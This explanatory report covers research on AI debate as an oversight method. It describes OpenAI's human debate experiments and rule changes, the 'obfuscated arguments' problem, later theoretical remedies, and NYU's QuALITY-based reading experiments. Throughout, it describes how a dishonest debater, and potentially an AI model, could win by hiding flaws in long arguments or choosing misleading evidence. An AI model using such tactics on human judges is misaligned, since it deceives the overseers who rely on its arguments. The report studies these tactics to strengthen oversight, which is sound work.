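The team hadn't tested this method in 2019, and readers quickly found problems with it. A* has a 50% chance of guessing correctly even when B has done nothing wrong, so a challenge carries no risk unless a wrong guess loses the debate. Even with that penalty, a dishonest team should challenge as soon as its chance of convincing the judge drops below 50%. The readers also asked what happens if the two answers are identical or differ only in style, and pointed out that a challenge lets A* see the whole debate, which gives A's team information that B's team doesn't get.

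One reader proposed replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question, so that A wins if B and B* answer differently. But B and B* could agree to always say yes, and A could ask something so obscure that even two honest partners might disagree. Another reader worried that B* might predict what B would say. None of these objections applies to cross-examining a saved copy of an AI system, but the team could test only the human version.

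Barnes and Christiano describe a simpler team method in their 2020 report. The teammate still reads the debate only up to the disputed statement, but then answers the cross-examination questions in the debater's place. This leaves no guess to exploit and gives debaters a strong reason to leave clear notes about what they mean. Barnes and Christiano recommend the method for that reason but give no results from it.

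### New rules for old loopholes

In August 2020 Barnes invited outsiders to attack the rules, which she called "somewhat complicated". If the first small pilot showed no flaw in the debate mechanism itself, she planned to bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The December 2020 report describes several more rule changes but no prize contest.

Under one new rule, both debaters answer a question and the judge decides which answer is *better*, rather than whether a claim is true. Deciding whether a claim is true can be confusing. The report gives the example of "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so the sentence could be false, or neither true nor false. If the debaters are instead asked "Is the King of France bald?", "France has no king" is a better answer than either "yes" or "no", and the judge can see that without a theory of truth. Each debater supports their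 answer with answers to smaller questions, and the opponent can suggest better ones.

This doesn't help if the original question is unclear. Disputes about its wording went to the question-definer, who could read other puzzles from the same set to learn what simplifications were normal. Barnes and Christiano thought most of these disputes came from using textbook puzzles, and wanted the debates to be about physics rather than wording.

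Another change dealt with arguments made up only of true statements, which give the honest debater no false claim to recurse on. The 2019 rules had already allowed objections to how claims fit together. The new rules added a fixed question to every round: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better? If the dishonest debater says that the iceberg sinks lower and the ice displaces more water, the honest debater can accept both statements and recurse on this question, arguing that they don't show that the bath overflows.

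Barnes and Christiano present the extra question and the change in what judges compare as solutions and explain their reasoning, but they don't describe any debates in which either one changed the result.

### Paying to choose the subject

In a debate with recursion, someone must also decide where to go next. If the judge chose, it would be guessing. The debaters know which alleged mistake is real, but only one of them wants the judge to find out. If the chooser were picked at random each time, the dishonest debater could use each of its turns to raise the same question again, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could evaluate. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

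OpenAI's solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, the choice goes to one of them at random. If neither is, the debate ends.

An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times to follow it down to a plainly false claim, then recover them by winning. For example, if each choice takes away one point and exposing a false claim earns twenty, an honest debater who gives up points for five rounds still comes out fifteen points ahead. A dishonest debater facing a correct argument can give up points just as often but will never reach a mistake that earns them back. The debaters' willingness to give up points therefore shows which of them knows where a real mistake is.

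That argument is about incentives, and Barnes and Christiano report no measurements of how people responded to the payments. The argument also assumes that the honest debater knows which claim is false.

### Scoring answers that are only probable

When debaters aren't sure whether a claim is true, the usual way of picking a winner rewards overconfidence. Suppose an honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98% likely, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever's estimate was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. Training a system to win as often as possible would therefore teach it to exaggerate.

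Barnes and Christiano's remedy is a proper scoring rule, which awards points so that a debater expects to score highest by stating the true probability. A standard example is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the debater gave to what happened. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores below zero.

| | Claim is true (98% of cases) | Claim is false (2% of cases) | Average score |
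|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater says 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| Dishonest debater says 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points higher when the claim is true, but the honest debater scores about 5.3 points higher when it is false, because the dishonest debater had called that result almost impossible. Over a hundred such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points on the 98 true ones and loses about 10.6 on the two false ones.

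The gap between the averages, about 0.086, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two debaters' probabilities, measured from the honest debater's. Barnes and Christiano describe it informally as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other. The rule works only if debaters try to maximise their average score instead of the number of debates they win. Developers can train an AI system to do that, but a human volunteer in a single debate may just want to win. The argument for the rule is mathematical, and the report includes no experiment that tests it.

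Probabilities also cause a problem when claims depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater says that claims A and B are true and together prove the honest answer wrong. The honest debater is certain that the honest answer is right, and so knows that at least one claim is false, but has no idea which. If the honest debater gives each claim a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude there is a 25% chance that both are true.

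The 2020 rules therefore make each answer conditional on the opponent's earlier ones. The honest debater says that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that if A is true, B has a 0% chance. These answers imply that A and B can't both be true, as the honest debater believes. This change also fixes the logic of the rules and has no reported test. It lets the honest debater express the belief that there is a mistake somewhere, but it can't help them decide whether to attack A or B.

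## What are obfuscated arguments, and why did OpenAI have no answer to them?

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion whose few flaws neither debater can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so the honest one knows the argument contains a mistake. But under OpenAI's rules the honest debater has to point to the mistake, and can only guess where it is. Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020 that dishonest debaters can often create such arguments, and said they had no fix.

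OpenAI's earlier rule changes all help an honest debater who knows what to attack. Cross-examination, for example, stops the opponent from shifting meanings to protect a weak step, but it doesn't help if neither debater knows which step is weak.

### The long computation problem

Barnes and colleagues had already encountered this difficulty in 2019 and called it the "long computation problem". If a debater couldn't show a flaw in the opponent's argument, the judge was supposed to treat the argument as correct. A dishonest debater could exploit this rule by making an argument too long or confusing for either side to understand.

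Their example comes from a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further, in which Barnes argued both sides. She believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, as long as its height stays the same and it loses no energy. The principle seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure, which would make its water squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't say which step failed.

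A judge might still have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on that, because the judge would then be weighing two whole arguments instead of ruling on one small claim.

They also described a counting problem that shows how a debater can lose track of an error. In the 2018 example of counting primes, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Suppose instead that both debaters can count exactly only in short ranges and have to estimate in longer ones, though they know the correct total for the whole range. Alice overstates the total by eight. She uses her estimates to spread the error evenly, so her count for each half is about four too high, for each quarter about two, and for each eighth about one. Bob's own estimates are too rough to reveal such small errors, so he picks a half at random each time.

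For the first three splits his choice doesn't matter, because every piece contains an error. After that, only one half of each piece can contain an error, and he has a 50% chance of choosing the other half. If he needs twenty splits to reach a range he can count, he has to guess correctly seventeen times in a row, which happens about once in 131,000 tries.

### Why the judge can't just reject long arguments

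Honest arguments can also be long and depend on many steps that all have to be right. A dishonest debater can therefore say about a sound argument what an honest debater says about an obfuscated one, that it has a mistake somewhere but they can't find it. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably free of mistakes and the other says probably isn't. Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge tell the two apart, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is also correct.

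A judge could tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one by knowing whether the doubting debater *would* have found a mistake if there were one. If so, the failure to find a mistake is evidence that the argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano limit the problem to debates in which the honest side can't establish this. The honest debater may not know whether it is true, or may know it only from an intuition built up over many examples, which is hard to convey to a judge.

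They illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has publicly identified the primes, but mathematical tests can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding a factor. The debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. The honest debater argues that it does because it fails one of these tests, and proves the test reliable in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that no prime number fails the test. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it.

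At least one of the dishonest claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could always identify a false claim could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that with numbers this large. The dishonest debater can reply that one of the two steps in the honest proof is wrong, without knowing which.

Barnes and Christiano call this example simplistic and don't believe it would cause trouble in a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would therefore be evidence for the proof, whereas the honest debater's failure to find a factor would not be evidence for the opponent's argument. One reader asked why the judge couldn't check the whole honest proof.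 Barnes and Christiano thought that in practice the dishonest argument would often be harder to recognise, noting that people have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

### One false claim in 1,024

An example from formal logic shows how quickly a flaw can disappear from view. The dishonest debater wants to prove a false claim, *F*, and picks another claim, *A*, which both debaters think is as likely to be true as false. The argument has two parts:

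- Claim 1: *A* is true.
- Claim 2: if *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together, claims 1 and 2 would prove *F*. In formal logic, an "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since *F* is false, claim 2 is false if *A* is true, and claim 1 is false if *A* is false. So exactly one of the claims is false, and neither debater knows which.

The dishonest debater now defends each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain claims, *B* and *C*:

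- Claim 1.1: if *B* is true, then *A* is true.
- Claim 1.2: if claim 1.1 is true, then *A* is true.
- Claim 2.1: if *C* is true, then claim 2 is true.
- Claim 2.2: if claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2 is true.

Again, only one of the four is false:

| *A* | The claim that settles the rest | The only false claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | *C* is true | 2.1 | 1/4 |
| True | *C* is false | 2.2 | 1/4 |
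| False | *B* is true | 1.1 | 1/4 |
| False | *B* is false | 1.2 | 1/4 |

Suppose *A* is false and *B* is true. Claim 1.1 is then an "if–then" statement with a true first part and a false second part, so it is false. Claim 1.2 is true, because an "if–then" statement with a false first part always counts as true. Claims 2.1 and 2.2 are true because claim 2 is.

After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. An honest debater who has to guess which branch to follow each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. Otherwise the debate ends on a true claim, and a judge who correctly accepts it gives the win to the dishonest debater.

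Letting debaters give up points to choose the next subject doesn't help either. If they lose one point for each choice and gain twenty for exposing a false claim, a debater who guesses for ten rounds loses ten points and gains back an average of 0.02. The rules on probability let the honest debater say that one of the 1,024 claims must be false, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

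### The physics arguments

The logic example is artificial, but as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could also produce an obfuscated argument on every physics question they had been studying. They drew such arguments as trees for three of the problems, which involved icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each point in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers on one level are supposed to imply the dishonest answer above them. At all the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the flaw, and the researchers saw no easier way to find it than to examine every point. One reader noticed that in the ball problem the honest debater had spread doubt evenly over the parts of the argument, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

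For comparison, they also drew parts of honest arguments. These already had about 30 points with less than half of the tree filled in. The largest gap between the debaters' probabilities for a final claim was roughly 100% versus 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably unreasonable to expect.

An honest argument about the three icebergs had more than 20 points, but only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of the other points, because the argument's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. To repair the argument, the debater would have had to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

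Honest arguments get this long partly because experts don't normally reason in steps that a layperson can check. They use shortcuts they trust from experience, and in a debate they must either justify those shortcuts or argue without them. Honest debaters therefore often present arguments that differ from how they reached their conclusions, so the judge can't expose an obfuscated argument by asking whether the debater came to believe the conclusion that way.

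This evidence is limited because the researchers built the trees themselves and don't report how many debates were lost to such arguments. The tactic also appeared in free-text debates, but the dishonest debater had so many other ways to evade and confuse that its effect was hard to judge. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, Barnes replied, "Not systematically," and said she would be excited to see such experiments. She also warned that people may not be naturally good at this strategy even if AI models could learn it, so experiments with people might not reveal the problem.

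Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play in a debate might require more computation than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations, and that the results were hard to tell from honest play.

### What debate can still check

OpenAI's researchers had hoped that AI debaters with limited computing power could unpack just the parts of a huge argument that the judge needed to see. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this was too optimistic. When the debaters can't find a flaw themselves, the judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for them to check in full or if it is robust. A robust argument's conclusion would be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong, so random checks would probably find one of the wrong steps.

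In terms of complexity theory, debate with limited debaters falls from NEXP or PSPACE to MA. MA, short for Merlin-Arthur, contains the problems for which one adviser can write a proof of manageable length that a checker with limited time, who may use random numbers, can verify. It is close to NP, the class that the 2018 analysis had associated with a single adviser, so in this analogy most of what the second debater was supposed to add is lost. Barnes and Christiano note that if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters could just write out their whole proofs and have a model trained to imitate human judgment look for flaws.

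They believed this was a serious restriction, because many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. An AI model that has learned its own concepts from data could be in the same position. The problem also affects iterated amplification, a related proposal in which copies of a model answer a hard question by dividing it into easier ones. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument there is a division that includes questions the model can't answer.

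Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted kind of argument in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find reasons to trust what a model has learned from its training data without verifying each answer through debate. They had been working on the second and wrote that it was "probably better investigated through ML experiments or theoretical research than through human experiments". People can imitate an AI debater's arguments, but their debates reveal little about how an AI model generalises from data.

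### Two suggested remedies

One reader of the report proposed that each debater write out a detailed argument, in language the judge understands, before the debate starts. The debaters would then quote from each other's text, and the honest one would look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement. Barnes agreed that this works, and said it was close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice. But the method handles only arguments short enough to write out in full, so it doesn't get beyond the complexity class MA.

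Another reader suggested debating the suspicion itself, with the honest debater arguing that the opponent's argument is the kind that hides its flaws. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but she worried that the honest debater's reasons might be impossible to defend in a debate. After solving many problems, a physicist may feel that one approach tends to get messy and another stays clean, but a judge who hasn't solved those problems can't check that feeling.

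### Doubly-efficient debate

Later theoretical work tried to find rules that would work for debaters with limited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one debater writes out every step of the reasoning behind an answer, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs computation proportional to *T* log *T*, only slightly more than solving the problem directly. The number of human judgments stays constant however large *T* is. For instance, a human rater could provide the training signal for an entire legal contract by reading a small, fixed number of its sentences. The honest debater has the advantage even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the result allows for human judges who don't always give the same answer.

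Obfuscation fails here because the whole argument is written out, so the honest debater can check each step until they find the mistake. The method therefore needs an argument that is short enough for an AI system to write out completely and made of steps that a person can judge.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why that may be too much to ask. An AI system might solve a problem with shortcuts learned from enormous amounts of data, while an version of the reasoning that a person could follow would be far too long to write out. Suppose the system's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. Explaining everything would take a million steps. With recursion, the debaters would write out the 1,000 steps and expand only one of them, for a total of 2,000. But then one debater can fill in the 1,000 steps with answers that neither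 side can verify, exactly one of which is wrong, and the other debater again has to guess which one.

The same post discusses letting the second debater challenge the first to solve similar subproblems, to prove that problems of that kind can be solved at all. The second debater would construct these test problems with a hidden solution, and so would know the right answer. This works for some kinds of problem but not others.

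### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept recursion but changed the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of looking for a false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and has to defend the subclaim in the next round. Her score depends on how far off Bob was and whether she got the direction right.

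Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten parts again, the error shrinks to about one point. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because she can't find the flaw either.

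However, an honest Alice must have an argument that isn't too sensitive to any one part. Otherwise, a dishonest Bob could change each estimate slightly and make the true conclusion look false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement ρ-stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ times ε.

One of their examples is the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing, however many studies there are. By contrast, ρ is 100 for a proof with 100 steps that must all hold. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof could be certain to be wrong.

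If the only argument an honest prover can find is unstable, the prover loses despite being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail, and suggest that software could check mathematical proofs while debate handles less formal evidence. They also assume that the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim in the honest argument. Their guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about some of them. They prove that Bob has a strategy within his computing limits, but their method of constructing it requires the true answers, so training would have to find it another way. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Three of the researchers traced the error to the definition of stability.

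In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post about the new method, Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote that it doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursion-based methods. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment.

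Jacob Pfau, a collaborator of Irving's, asked why the new result shouldn't change people's minds. He thought many of them had feared that obfuscation would let a liar win, and the new result shows how to prevent that. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem differently, since anyone can stop liars from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had wanted a way to accept honest arguments that are long and fragile, and she didn't think the new method solved the examples in their report. She pointed out that its stability requirement rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate.

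Barnes was less certain than in 2020 about how common the problem is. She found it plausible that debaters can't make obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics. They might have made more robust arguments by using independent lines of evidence.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presented a simpler method for the same stable problems, with a guarantee that holds for every question. If Bob shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion. If Alice is lying, a single debate with *d* rounds catches her with a probability of at least 1 in ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, and repeating the debate raises the odds. In the drug example, with ρ equal to 4, a two-round debate would catch her with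 a probability of at least 1 in 16, even if each round had hundreds of subclaims.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only through questions and answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover, but it needs either a computation that tolerates some wrong judgments or judgments that follow a simple algebraic pattern. Barnes and Christiano's logic example tolerates no wrong judgments. Each claim in it depends on two others that must both be true, so ρ is 2. After ten rounds, the new method catches the liar once in 1,024 debates, the same rate as guessing.

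## Why test debate on questions about long stories?

In OpenAI's physics debates, an honest debater could know that an argument was wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Questions about a story avoid most of that difficulty, because the evidence is in the text and the debater can reread it. OpenAI had tried hidden texts only briefly, but the NYU group built its experiments on them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of question that people can't easily check. Some depend on dense technical writing that only an expert understands. The group chose the other kind, which depend on a text so long that finding the answer takes a lot of time.

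### What a hidden story offers, and what it leaves out

The main advantage of using long stories is that researchers don't need to hire experts. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the NYU group's work, Bowman (2023) said the stories take 20 to 45 minutes to read. Anyone who reads one carefully knows enough to debate it, and the same person can judge a debate about a story they haven't read. Because the events are invented, the judge can't answer from general knowledge.

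Software can check a debater's quotations against the story, so a dishonest debater can choose misleading evidence but can't make any up. Researchers also have a target for the judge's accuracy. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked on NYU's later experiment, described the aim as helping a judge who hasn't read the story answer as accurately as people who have.

However, the judge sees more of the story with every quotation. In the later experiment, Michael and colleagues let each debater quote up to 250 characters per turn from stories that averaged 27,700 characters. One round could therefore reveal up to 1.8% of an average story, and about 55 rounds could reveal all of it. As Bowman pointed out, the judge could then read the story and ignore the debaters. Stories are therefore a poor way to test very long debates. The judges also have to stay off the internet,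 where the stories are freely available.

A bigger limitation is that a hidden story creates an information gap but no skill gap. Once a debater quotes the right paragraph, the judge can understand it as well as the debater does. To create a skill gap, Bowman's group later built GPQA, a set of science questions written by people with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry. Experts from other fields did poorly on these questions even after searching the web for half an hour or more.

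Success on stories would therefore not show that a judge can learn unfamiliar physics from a debate, or that debate works when arguments are obfuscated. Failure would be more worrying, because the honest debater can point to a text that the judge can understand.

### Programs that choose one-sided evidence

Two earlier experiments had tested parts of this idea on people. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) used reading exams for Chinese students of English. For each possible answer, a program picked the sentence from the passage that would most convince another program, the judge model, that the answer was right. The researchers then showed the sentence to people who had not seen the passage and asked them to answer the question.

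They tested 100 questions from each of two exam collections. One collection, RACE, has four options per question. The table shows how often people chose the answer that a sentence was meant to support, for the program whose sentences persuaded them most often.

| What people saw besides the question and options | Supported answer was right | Supported answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.5% | 15.8% |
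| One sentence chosen by the program | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| One sentence chosen by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |

A single sentence quoted from the passage nearly doubled the appeal of a wrong answer, raising it by about 15 percentage points. The right answer gained about 22 points, which gave it an advantage, but not a decisive one. The program was about as persuasive as the people who did the same task.

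Perez and colleagues then showed people the sentences chosen for all the answers at once, which is closer to a debate. On RACE, people read 3.3 sentences on average instead of 18.2. With the best selection methods, they answered 73.2% of questions correctly, compared with 82.3% with the whole passage. On the other collection, DREAM, they scored 83.8% with the best method and 93.0% with the whole passage.

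These results show that short extracts can replace most of a passage, but they don't show that competition helped. When a person picked the sentences without favouring any answer, readers scored 73.5% on RACE and 82.3% on DREAM, almost the same as with competing programs. Some of the competing programs did worse than choosing the sentences that most resembled the question. The programs also couldn't explain their evidence or answer each other, and the passages were short enough to read in a few minutes.

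### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge an argument about a text when each of them saw only a small part of it. The texts were film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert (an Ought employee who had read the whole review) wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

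Each judge saw one step and decided either whether the quotations supported a smaller claim or whether the smaller claims, if true, supported the main one. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. OpenAI's rules on recursion use a similar idea.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments. Without evidence, the judges' median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, so they were starting from ignorance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

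That result is weaker than it looks, because Ought chose the passing mark and the way of combining judgments after seeing the data. Other settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Breaking the argument into smaller claims also did not clearly work better than showing quotations for the main claim directly (65%).

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the review mentioned, for example, that one was a college graduate. But the clues were scattered, and the second expert had only 200 characters of quotation to correct the impression. A sentence of explanation might have been enough, but Ought's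 rules allowed only quotations in reply. Ought recommended changing that rule.

### How the NYU group built QuALITY

Film reviews and exam passages are short enough that a judge could read them. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) provides 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 much longer texts, which average 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Of these, 285 are stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. The rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction.

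The group hired 22 writers, half of whom had taught literature or English at a high school or college. For each text, a writer read it and wrote ten questions with four possible answers each. Writers earned $12.50 per text, plus a $1.20 bonus for every question that careful readers answered as the writer intended but most hurried readers got wrong. They earned no bonus for questions that were vague or that a quick search could answer.

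The hurried readers were workers on Mechanical Turk who had passed a reading test. Five of them tried each question. They could study the question and options for as long as they liked, but then had 45 seconds to answer. For the first 40 seconds, they could skim the text or search it for keywords, and then it disappeared. They answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

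The group mixed in some questions that could be answered in 45 seconds, such as who spoke a particular line. The workers got 83.8% of those right, which suggests that they were trying and that the ordinary questions were harder to answer by searching. They improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, so whether a question counted as hard depended partly on when they saw it.

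Three to five other readers, with no time limit, read the text, answered the questions and said whether each one had a single best answer. Pang and colleagues took the majority's choice as the correct answer, and dropped questions that had no majority or that most readers called ambiguous or unanswerable. Individual readers agreed with the final answers 91.2% of the time, but their own votes had helped decide those answers. For an independent estimate, the group gave each of 367 questions to three new readers. The majority answer was right 93.5% of the time.

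About half the questions, 3,360 in all, went into a subset called HARD. Most people who read the story answered each of these correctly, but most people who only skimmed it got it wrong. A debate experiment needs questions like these because the debaters can learn the answer, while a judge who gets only a brief look at the text probably can't.

Most of the questions that skimmers get wrong can still be answered without the whole story. Readers rated 81% of the HARD questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context, but only 26% as needing a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests for AI models that reuses 202 of the questions, reports that most questions in QuALITY can be solved by extracting paragraphs. This suits debate, since the honest debater only has to find the right passage and explain it. But if one or two quoted sentences are enough to show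 the judge the answer, the experiment measures the effect of the quotation more than the effect of the debate.

In 2021 the best AI model that Pang and colleagues tested scored 55.4%, and one that saw only the questions and options scored 43.3%. On NYU MLL's *QuALITY* leaderboard, last updated in September 2024, the best system scores 83.1% on all the questions and 77.3% on HARD. That system used GPT-4o, so its score is too old to show what the models of 2026 can do. Newer tests of long reading use much longer texts, up to two million words in *LongBench v2*. The 2021 scores explain why NYU's first debaters were people, since language models did not yet read reliably enough to argue about a story.

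### When a wrong answer is defensible

A physics puzzle is supposed to have one right answer, and OpenAI discarded puzzles that turned out to have two. A single right answer is harder to ensure with questions about stories. Pang and colleagues classified 500 of their questions by the reasoning required, and 27.8% called for interpretation or an understanding of symbolism. Some are about the tone of a story, what is ironic about a policy, or what will happen to a character after the story ends. Such questions were slightly more common in HARD (30%) than among the easier questions (25%).

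Questions about motives can have the same problem. One asks why a character called Syme accepted a mission with a man named Tate. The official answer is that he expected to collect a reward along the way. The other options are that he needed a way back to Earth, that he respected Tate, and that he had no plan for his life. People often do things for several reasons. If the story also shows that Syme wanted to go home, a debater assigned that answer can make a reasonable case using accurate quotes and no false claims. If the judge is persuaded, the result will count as a failure of debate, even though the honest debater had no lie to expose.

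The selection of questions makes this more likely. An experiment needs wrong answers that somebody can argue for, and Perez and colleagues looked for questions with more than one defensible answer. When they tried a collection without such questions, their programs could only learn to argue for the truth. The NYU group likewise picked wrong answers that had tempted QuALITY's readers. The HARD subset adds to the problem, because hurried readers will also miss questions whose official answers are doubtful. When the new readers checked the official answers, their majority vote matched the official answer on 97.0% of the easier questions but only 89.1% of the HARD ones.

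Later experiments tried to remove doubtful questions. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and so did *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a study with AI debaters. But most questions in the NYU experiment had only three such readers. If one person in five would prefer a different answer after reading the whole story, all three readers will still choose the official answer about half the time.

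## Did one argument for each answer help judges who had 90 seconds?

In the NYU group's first experiment, which Parrish and colleagues published in April 2022, one writer argued for the correct answer to a question about a story, another argued for a wrong one, and neither could reply. A judge then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, with access to both arguments and the story. Judges did better when they saw the quotations the writers had picked out, but adding the arguments didn't make them any more accurate.

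The group also hoped to train language models to argue for each of several possible answers, with evidence that a person could check. The arguments could serve as training data, but only if arguments of this kind helped people.

### Writing the arguments

The group advertised for writers on the freelancing website Upwork, and 112 people applied. Of these, 24 completed a paid trial in which they read a story and wrote ten arguments about it. Two researchers rated how convincing the arguments were and how useful their quotations were, and the group hired the 14 best writers.

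Each argument could be up to 500 characters, or about 80 words. The writer supported it with one to three snippets from the story, each up to 250 characters, and cited them by number so that a judge could see which snippet supported which claim. Over the whole project, each writer defended correct and wrong answers about equally often.

The group paid writers $18 per story, plus a bonus each time a judge chose the answer they had defended. The bonus was 10 cents for a correct answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Judges were right roughly 70% of the time, so the average bonus per judge was about 15 cents for defending a wrong answer and 7 cents for defending a correct one.

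The writers didn't learn which answer was officially correct until they saw the judges' verdicts. They had read the story and could usually work it out, but some may have argued for a wrong answer in good faith. In OpenAI's physics debates, by contrast, the dishonest debaters knew their answer was wrong.

The group released 2,944 of the arguments, which cover 1,472 questions about 112 texts. It withheld arguments about texts in QuALITY's private test set and dropped questions that turned out to be ambiguous.

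### Choosing a wrong answer worth defending

Each QuALITY question has three wrong answers, and the group chose one for the debate using votes that QuALITY's readers had already cast. A wrong answer qualified if at least three of the five hurried readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the readers with unlimited time had named it the most tempting wrong answer. If no wrong answer qualified, the group discarded the question. In about half of the remaining questions, the wrong answer met both criteria.

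One question in QuALITY's records on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, asks why a space pilot's retirement matters so much to the department that employs him. The correct answer is that training a replacement takes time and money, and nobody else is ready. Two of the three careful readers thought the most tempting wrong answer was that the world has too few working people. None of the five hurried readers chose that answer, but it still qualifies under the rule.

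Three of those five hurried readers got the question right, so it isn't in QuALITY's HARD subset. The paper's title refers to "hard" questions, but its selection rule allows some that most people can answer after skimming the story.

### Was the spaceman humble?

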